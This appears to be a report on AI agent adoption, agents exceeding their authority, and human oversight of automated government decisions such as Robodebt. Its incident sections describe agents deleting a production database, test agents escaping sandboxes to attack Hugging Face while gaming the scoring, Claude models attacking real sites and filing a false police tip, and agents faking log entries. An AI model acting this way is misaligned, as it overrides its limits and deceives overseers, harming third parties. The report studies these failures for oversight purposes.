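Claude Code's users are far from typical workers. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, in the latest Census Bureau figures, 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, rising to over 60% in computing and publishing. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) put the overall figure between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. The bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so older figures aren't comparable.

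Counting firms makes AI use look rarer than counting workers does, because a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same Census survey, put adoption at 18% of firms in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when weighted by number of employees. People can also use AI without their employer's knowledge. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in late 2025, when about 18% of firms reported using AI.

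Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. Much of this use doesn't involve agents. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that employees mostly use AI for writing, research and problem-solving.

Heavy use is also concentrated in a small group. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer survey of 38,375 US adults, which found that 55% of workers don't use AI for work even once a month. The 9% who said it saves them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved. A national average can therefore stay low while workers in a few occupations hand over much of their work to AI.

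Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, asked about agents specifically. At organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said theirs was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The surveys measure quite different things:

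| Survey | Who answered for whom | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported by Lichtenberg | US businesses for themselves | Using AI in any business function | 25% |
| Gallup | US employees for themselves | Using AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff and executives for large organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |

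The 40% includes any company that is scaling agents in at least one function, such as IT, so it doesn't measure how much of the work agents do at these organisations. Across all respondents, no more than 12% were scaling agents in any single function. None of these figures show how people supervise the agents, or whether they do.

### Surveys from companies with something to sell

McKinsey paid for its own survey and has a commercial interest in the results, because it advises companies on how to use AI. But it also reported a finding that doesn't help it sell that advice, which is that only 37% of respondents saw any effect of AI on operating profit. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the 1,719 responses came from 97 countries, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Among the 1,490 who answered a question about their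 own experience with AI, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may know that their company has bought agents without knowing what employees let the agents do.

Surveys by companies that sell tools for controlling agents call for even more caution, especially when they report that firms have dropped human review or found "rogue" agents. The seller gains from an alarming result and also chooses the questions. Suppose a seller asks firms, "Has an AI agent in your organisation ever taken an unintended action?" Both a misfiled document and a stolen password would count. If a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a year and one in 10,000 is unintended, the firm has a 63% chance of having to answer yes within a year. The seller could then report that most firms have had rogue agents, even though the agents behaved as intended 99.99% of the time.

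Asking companies whether they have dropped human review can also give misleading results. A company that adopted auto mode could truthfully answer that people no longer approve each action, even though auto mode's classifier may stop more dangerous commands than its staff did. Surveyors would learn more by asking what actions agents may take without approval, who examines the results, and how many serious errors that person found last month. Respondents who don't examine the work would still have few errors to report.

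### Personal agents that spend money

Consumers now have agents that can act in their name. According to Passi and Singh, when OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask before doing anything consequential. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its newer personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, including on their own initiative.

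Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions is a poor guide to agents that handle people's email and shopping, because it comes from a sample dominated by software work. An agent that answers a person's email takes an irreversible action every time it sends a message. A shopper can often return an unwanted purchase, but only if she notices it. Unlike a company with an accounts department, she probably has nobody else to check her orders against her bank statement.

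Approval prompts would give her some protection, but she may tire of them as developers did. Automatic review might work better, and Anthropic's October change brings it to people who use Claude for things other than coding. But the figures Anthropic published in support of auto mode cover only Claude Code, and a classifier that recognises a command to delete a database may not recognise that a customer didn't want the more expensive hotel.

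Passi and Singh warn that people who supervise agents can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. A consumer who connected her own bank account to an agent is in an especially weak position, because she agreed to purchases in general but didn't see the one that went wrong.

### What coding records can't show about other work

Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's February sample were software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Coding is unusually easy to supervise after the fact, because a developer can run a program, compare it with the previous version and undo a change before any customer sees it. A lawyer has no such test for a contract and may learn about a bad clause only when the other side relies on it.

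Anthropic warns that users may move from approving actions to watching for trouble more slowly, or in a different way, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Managers in such fields could keep approving every action, which would be slow, or they could copy developers' habits without the tests developers have. The coding records can't show which they will do.

Anthropic's June study included lawyers, managers and others outside software. When they used Claude Code to write software, they reached verified success in 29% of sessions, close to the 34% for people in software jobs. This shows that they could direct an agent to write code, but not that they could supervise one doing legal or financial work. Anthropic also judged success from the transcripts, without knowing whether anyone later used the software. The study left out sessions that ran without a person taking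 part, which make up a substantial share of use and probably get the least human supervision.

To find out how well people supervise an agent that pays suppliers, researchers would need records from the firms that use it. The records would have to show which payments staff questioned, which ones the firm later tried to recover, and how many of the unquestioned payments an independent audit found to be wrong.

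## Reported cases of agents exceeding their authority

Companies rarely publish records of how their agents behave, but some failures become public because the damage is visible or the company discloses them. The best reports establish what the agent had permission to do, what it did, who noticed, whether anyone could undo it, and who bore the losses.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In late April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It then deleted the production database, which held the live records, along with the backups.

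PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers can't run their businesses without the company's software. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, puts the outage at 30 hours. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), Railway, which hosted the data, helped recover it.

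Three things had to go wrong. The agent met a problem and chose to solve it by deleting data, which was a bad choice whatever access it had. It was able to delete the data because it used an access token, a kind of digital key, that also worked on the live system. The damage lasted because the same command removed the backups. The command would have produced an error message if the token had been limited to the staging environment, and PocketOS could have restored its records without Railway's help if the backups had been stored elsewhere. A tired employee with the same token could have done the same damage, so a firm can fix the last two weaknesses without knowing anything about AI.

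The "confession" in Crane's title is weak evidence of why the agent made the deletion. A language model can fluently explain its mistakes when asked, but an explanation written afterward may not describe what caused them.

A person on the loop, monitoring the agent as it worked, would have had nine seconds to notice the command and stop it. If the agent had needed approval from a person in the loop, she could have taken as long as she liked, but she might still have approved the command, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands they saw. Limits set in advance would have been the most dependable protection. Much of the harm fell on the rental companies, which had no part in deciding what the agent could access.

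### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. The agents therefore had permission to hack, but according to KQED, nobody told them to leave the sandbox.

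OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for many of its internal systems.

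The attack seems to have started with impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their method too and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the agents were after the solutions. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check the method, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in and could have submitted the flags they already had.

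Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their authority. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another decided against running code on Hugging Face's systems, then reversed its decision when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no more right to attack Hugging Face than it did. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. An agent that pays suppliers could make the same mistake if it accepted another agent's word that a manager had approved a payment.

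OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders responsible for security incidents did not grasp its significance, even in July |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to agents misusing a shared server during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
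| 5 July | An outage and another alert revealed that agents had taken over the server | OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected an intruder | It cut off access, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day linked them to Hugging Face |

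The victim therefore detected and stopped the attack before the agents' owner knew about it. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of what its agents were doing among the main findings of the company's report.

OpenAI says the monitors it uses to read agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested this after the breach, when it knew what to look for. In June, an alert did reach people who could have stopped the run. They had enough information to investigate, but they misjudged it and let the run continue.

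OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, responders would have had to pause it by default if the alert had counted as severe enough, and this change may do more for control than an extra monitor would.

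Reversing the damage took longer than stopping the tests. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the family responsible, but it found another running copy and shut that down on 29 July. Stopping the original agents would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running a different model had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace the stolen credentials, but it couldn't recover the private data that the agents had copied, some of which they had put in public datasets.

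Hugging Face also had to investigate an attack it had not provoked. Its staff worked around the clock and brought in outside specialists. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial AI models it first tried for the analysis refused to help because their safety rules couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own computers. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that chief executive Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and moved staff to safety work. As of late August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

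The case is limited evidence about agents in ordinary use. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A firm that uses OpenAI's public products is therefore much less likely to see this behaviour, but a firm that runs millions of agents could still see it even after a hundredfold reduction.

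The investigators also had to supervise agents of their own. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues found no lies in the analysis but can't rule them out. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents under study had faked, apparently as small tests of the technique.

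OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential details from the published report. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, also observed the main events, so the evidence for them doesn't come from this inquiry alone. The agents' motives and the extent of their tampering are less certain.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's models also reached real systems during tests. In the first cases Anthropic disclosed, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, and that Claude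 Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

These agents had permission to attack a target that the testers mistakenly described as simulated. That mistake doesn't fully excuse the models, because when Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. But the incidents were narrower than OpenAI's. Each involved a single agent that kept to its assigned exercise and didn't try to hide what it had done, and some of the agents tried to stop.

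On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Here the agents were meant to have internet access, but permission to visit a website doesn't include permission to do everything the site makes possible.

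In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. If a detective had believed it, it could have wasted days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and the Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

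The difference in detection times makes sense. An intruder who spends days inside a company's servers sets off alarms the company installed to detect intruders. Police who invite tips from the public expect some to be false, and a false tip from an agent looks much like one from a person. Only Anthropic had the record of who wrote the tip, so the police depended on Anthropic to find that record and tell them.

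Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could do this quickly because no customer depended on these tests. However, tests without the internet show less about how an agent will behave when it has access. Anthropic has also added an automatic monitor, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which looks for agents that probe the limits of a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The monitor blocks these actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

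### A lawsuit and worried staff

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

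OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and notices to the organisations affected. It also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office on industry safety standards.

Nobody claims that OpenAI ordered the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as saying that Hugging Face believes there was "no malicious intent". Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI's timeline partly supports this, because its staff knew in June that agents were misusing a shared server and let the test continue. Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped its test when it received the warning.

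A week later, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. According to its article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

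OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back.

This is testimony and should be weighed differently from a log or a technical report. The employees are among the few people who have seen these models work, but outsiders can't examine the tests they describe. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The Hugging Face case supports Anthropic's reply, because the model that led the attack harmed another company even though OpenAI never intended to release it.

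### Why the cases don't give a rate

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. Given the reported cases, it is no longer reasonable to assume that agents will stay isolated because their owners intended it, or that they will stop once they recognise that they have exceeded their authority. The cases can also show how people discovered the failures, which helps in designing oversight. They can't show how often agents fail, because neither the number of failures nor the number of times agents could have failed is known.

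Smalley reports the lawsuit's claim that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Even a full list wouldn't give a failure rate, which also depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and how many failures it missed. If it had run a million tests and caught half of the failures, 80 known incidents would mean 160 failures, or one in 6,250 tests. If it had run a billion tests and caught only one failure in a hundred, the same 80 incidents would mean 8,000 failures, but a lower rate of one in 125,000 tests.

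The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. If OpenAI improved its monitoring and caught twice the share of failures, its count would double with no change in its agents' behavior. A company that counts few incidents may have safe agents or poor monitoring.

The closest thing to a measured rate comes from Anthropic, which scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet and attacked real systems. That is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to fail in this way. All four incidents came from tests by the same partner. If, for example, the partner's mistake had connected 400 runs to the internet, the rate among those runs would be one in a hundred. The scan could also detect only the kinds of incident Anthropic searched for, and the October report described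 other kinds of unintended action.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. To show how often incidents happen, the logs would also have to record how many agents ran, what access they had and how much of their work anyone checked. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what the companies must report.

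Ordinary businesses have even less reason to report failures, and surveys about "rogue" agents are a poor substitute for such reports. The PocketOS case became widely known because its founder wrote about it, after an outage that customers almost certainly noticed. A firm whose agent pays a supplier twice may not notice. If it does, it will probably ask for its money back and tell nobody else.

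## Automated decisions in government and the legal duty of human oversight

If a firm's agent keeps paying a supplier late, the supplier can look for another customer, but a person whose benefit a government office cuts can't apply to a different government and may have to live with the decision while she disputes it. The public does have ways to control a government that it doesn't have with a firm. A court can declare a decision unlawful, a parliament can change the rules, and an auditor can demand the records. In two scandals that predate AI agents, these controls took years to work.

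### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the scheme often took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have been earning while on benefits and gets a demand for money she doesn't owe.

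The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide. The scheme was budgeted to save A$4.8 billion but had a net cost of about A$565 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the commission's findings.

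The software applied the rule that officials had chosen. In the scheme's first year, staff processed cases manually but already used averaging far more than before. The automated version started in July 2016. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission as saying that this phase involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people. By the run-up to Christmas, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. UTS (2023) points out that the letters didn't explain the basis of the debt, so people could hardly challenge it. Automation therefore applied an unlawful rule to many more cases and removed the staff who might have noticed that a particular debt made no sense. The commission called the removal of people a key factor in the harm.

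Some officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the department in charge of social security policy advised that debts based on averaging might be unlawful. The same year, the department that paid the benefits found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. It then removed averaging from the description of the scheme that went to cabinet, but still planned to use it. The commission blamed a drive for savings and a culture in which officials avoided giving their superiors bad news. It also found that the minister for social services had allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to make an obvious inquiry, a finding he rejects.

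In early 2017, after a public outcry, the government restored a manual step before any debt was calculated by averaging. This did not affect whether the debts were lawful. Over the next three financial years, 52% to 66% of the debts still involved averaging.

Other safeguards failed too. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt. The department kept averaging other people's incomes and didn't appeal against the ruling, though an appeal would have drawn attention to it. Decisions at this level of the tribunal weren't published, so few people could use them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme that year, but according to a summary by the Attorney-General's Department, two departments acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office. In 2019 the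 Ombudsman cut a section on legality from a second report after the head of the department that paid the benefits objected to it.

Two women finally ended the scheme by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. The government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases, but the lawsuits led it to ask the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, for an opinion. By October, its lawyers had advised that it had no arguable defence in the second case. On 19 November, two years and eight months after Carney's ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

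### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more childcare benefit than was fair. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs herself often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its risk indicators.

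The model affected who came under suspicion, but the all-or-nothing repayments came from a strict reading of the law, which officials applied and the country's highest administrative court upheld for years. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, the administrative courts and parliament, which had written the law.

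As in Australia, there were early warnings. In 2017 one of the tax authority's own lawyers advised that it should compensate a group of parents, and the national ombudsman recommended the same. Lawyers for the parents, journalists and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure until the court changed its reading of the law in October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

No official reviewed cases during Robodebt's worst phase. In the Dutch system, an official reviewed every application the model flagged, but this didn't protect the parents because the officials worked under the same harsh rules and couldn't see why the model had flagged an application. People can't always rely on the courts either. A lawsuit ended Robodebt, but Dutch judges contributed to the harm for most of the affair.

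### Systems that advise and systems that decide

There is little official evidence about what governments use AI agents for. The US federal government's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. The inventory predates most work with agents. It also doesn't show how many decisions people have handed over to AI, because it counts a tool that summarises documents the same as one that helps to decide thousands of cases.

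It can also be hard to tell from the law whether a system advises or decides. A well-documented case in 2026 is Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which is a set of fixed rules rather than an agent. An assessor enters information about an older person's needs, and algorithms determine how much government-funded care the person gets at home and how urgently. According to emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official formally decides each person's level of care but must follow the method that the rules prescribe. This gives effective authority over the decision to whoever wrote the method.

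Assessors lost the power to override the tool on 1 November 2025. At a Senate inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they couldn't overrule the algorithm, according to Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The department argues that money is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. This is a serious argument, since professionals in the European Commission's experiment made a fair AI's decisions less neutral by overruling it. But an assessor who has met the person may know something that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

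The Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the public couldn't tell how answers led to results. It recommended a law that would let officials replace clinically inappropriate results with their own decisions. The department only noted this recommendation, but the government plans to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027. The report shows a lack of control, but it doesn't show how often the tool was wrong because the Ombudsman didn't test whether its results were correct.

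Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. The rise suggests that more people dispute their results, but it doesn't show how often they are right.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can pass a law authorising such decisions.

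The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an office could have someone click "approve" on every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a decision would still be automated if an official had to accept the algorithm's result.

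Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These systems include those that help decide who receives essential public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU AI Act doesn't clearly require an organisation using an AI system to carry out the oversight measures its supplier specified. The supplier must build in oversight measures or tell the organisation what to put in place. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if serious risks arise. A court might interpret the duty to follow the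 supplier's instructions as requiring the specified measures too, but a benefits office that wanted to do the minimum could argue that it doesn't.

The Act may also miss some agents altogether. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, and suppliers usually classify their own systems. A general office agent intended for email and documents might not count as high-risk, even if a caseworker starts using it to assess claims.

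A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Late technical standards were a key reason for the delay. A claimant who objects to an automated decision in 2026 can therefore rely on Article 22 but not on Article 14.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a legal duty of human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the duty then legitimises flawed systems, because a government can justify adopting an algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject by promising that a person will supervise it, and can blame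 that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm.

Later experiments with AI agents support Green's claim about the limits of human oversight, since supervisors missed a large share of the faults that researchers planted. But those supervisors mostly saw only what the agent or its display showed them. An aged-care assessor who has talked to the person being assessed has her own information and can recognise a bad result without understanding the algorithm. Green's argument is weaker where officials have such knowledge and the power to act on it.

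Another reply is that officials do more than catch errors. They can listen to a claimant, explain a decision and refuse to carry out one they think is unlawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors about Robodebt in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. Her warnings didn't stop the scheme, but the department could have acted on them.

Institutional review can also fail. Robodebt went through cabinet, where ministers were supposed to examine its legal risks, but the document they were given was misleading. Green's proposal would have helped only if someone independent had also seen the legal advice and the finding about the 95% of debts. It would still improve on a law that only requires a person to be present, because an agency would have to test its reviewers before relying on them.

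### What agents add

An agent could have avoided Robodebt's basic mistake of averaging people's income across fortnights. Averaging was tempting because it was expensive to have staff collect payslips for hundreds of thousands of people. An agent could write to each employer, read the payslips and calculate the right amount for every fortnight. Agents might make decisions fairer where governments now use crude rules to save labour.

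Agents would also be harder to supervise. Reviewing 20,000 notices a week for ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, the work of roughly 90 full-time officials. If agents also opened more cases because investigations took less work, the office would need still more reviewers.

Gardhouse and colleagues add that agents may delegate to subagents. Suppose one subagent finds a claimant's tax record, a second calculates her income and a third drafts the letter. If the first retrieves the record of someone else with the same name, the other two may do their work perfectly, and the official will see a clear, well-argued letter based on the wrong person's income. The official could catch the mistake if the letter came with the original tax record, but probably not from the agents' summary of it.

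Robodebt relied on one rule, so a lawyer could read it and reject it for everyone at once. An agent that weighs each case separately may have no single rule like this. It might treat two similar claimants differently, and a court that found one decision unlawful might learn little about whether the others were lawful. A government could limit this problem by using the agent to collect the facts and a published rule to decide the result.

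Some steps can't be undone. An office can repay a benefit that its agent wrongly stopped, but a family that was evicted in the meantime may not get its home back. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that emergency switches work only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger them, and that reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. The first warning applies mainly to automatic switches, since a person can press a stop button for reasons nobody foresaw. But that person must first notice the problem, and Robodebt's victims knew something was wrong long before anyone who could stop the scheme acted.

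### Approval, appeal, audit and suspension

Approval by an official is only one way to control automated decisions, and it works on one case at a time:

| Safeguard | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval by an official** | One decision, before it takes effect | The official may lack time, information or the power to refuse |
| **Appeal** | One decision, afterwards | The person affected has to understand the decision and contest it |
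| **Audit** | The rule or system behind many decisions | The auditor needs honest records and the power to demand them |
| **Suspension** | All further decisions | People who depend on the service need another way to get it |

An appeal is essential for the person who brings it, but appeals are a weak defence against a mistake that affects everybody. Suppose an office sends 400,000 wrong demands, 2% of the recipients appeal and all of them win. The appeals correct 8,000 demands and leave 392,000 in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that individual review could have no noticeable effect on a failure as large as Robodebt. Appeals would correct more mistakes if an agency that lost one had to either challenge the ruling or stop using the method in every case. The commission made a milder recommendation to publish significant tribunal decisions and bring them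 to senior officials' attention.

An audit can find a systematic fault with very little work. If an auditor had recalculated 20 averaged debts by hand before Robodebt began, about 19 would probably have come to a different amount. Approving every notice would have meant checking 20,000 a week. But the auditor needs more power than the Ombudsman used in 2017, when the office had to rely on departments that were misleading it.

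The commission recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions, give people a clear path to review, and consider having a body monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Three years after the commission's report, the Ombudsman found that the aged-care tool did not meet the recommendation on review and published rules or the one on auditing. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes a private member's bill that would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review mandatory across federal services.

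Carney, who made the 2017 tribunal ruling, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then better protect individual rights and might help against systemic harm, but do little about its structural causes. Robodebt supports this view, because officials under pressure to find savings had reasons to ignore a published rule or an auditor's warning too.

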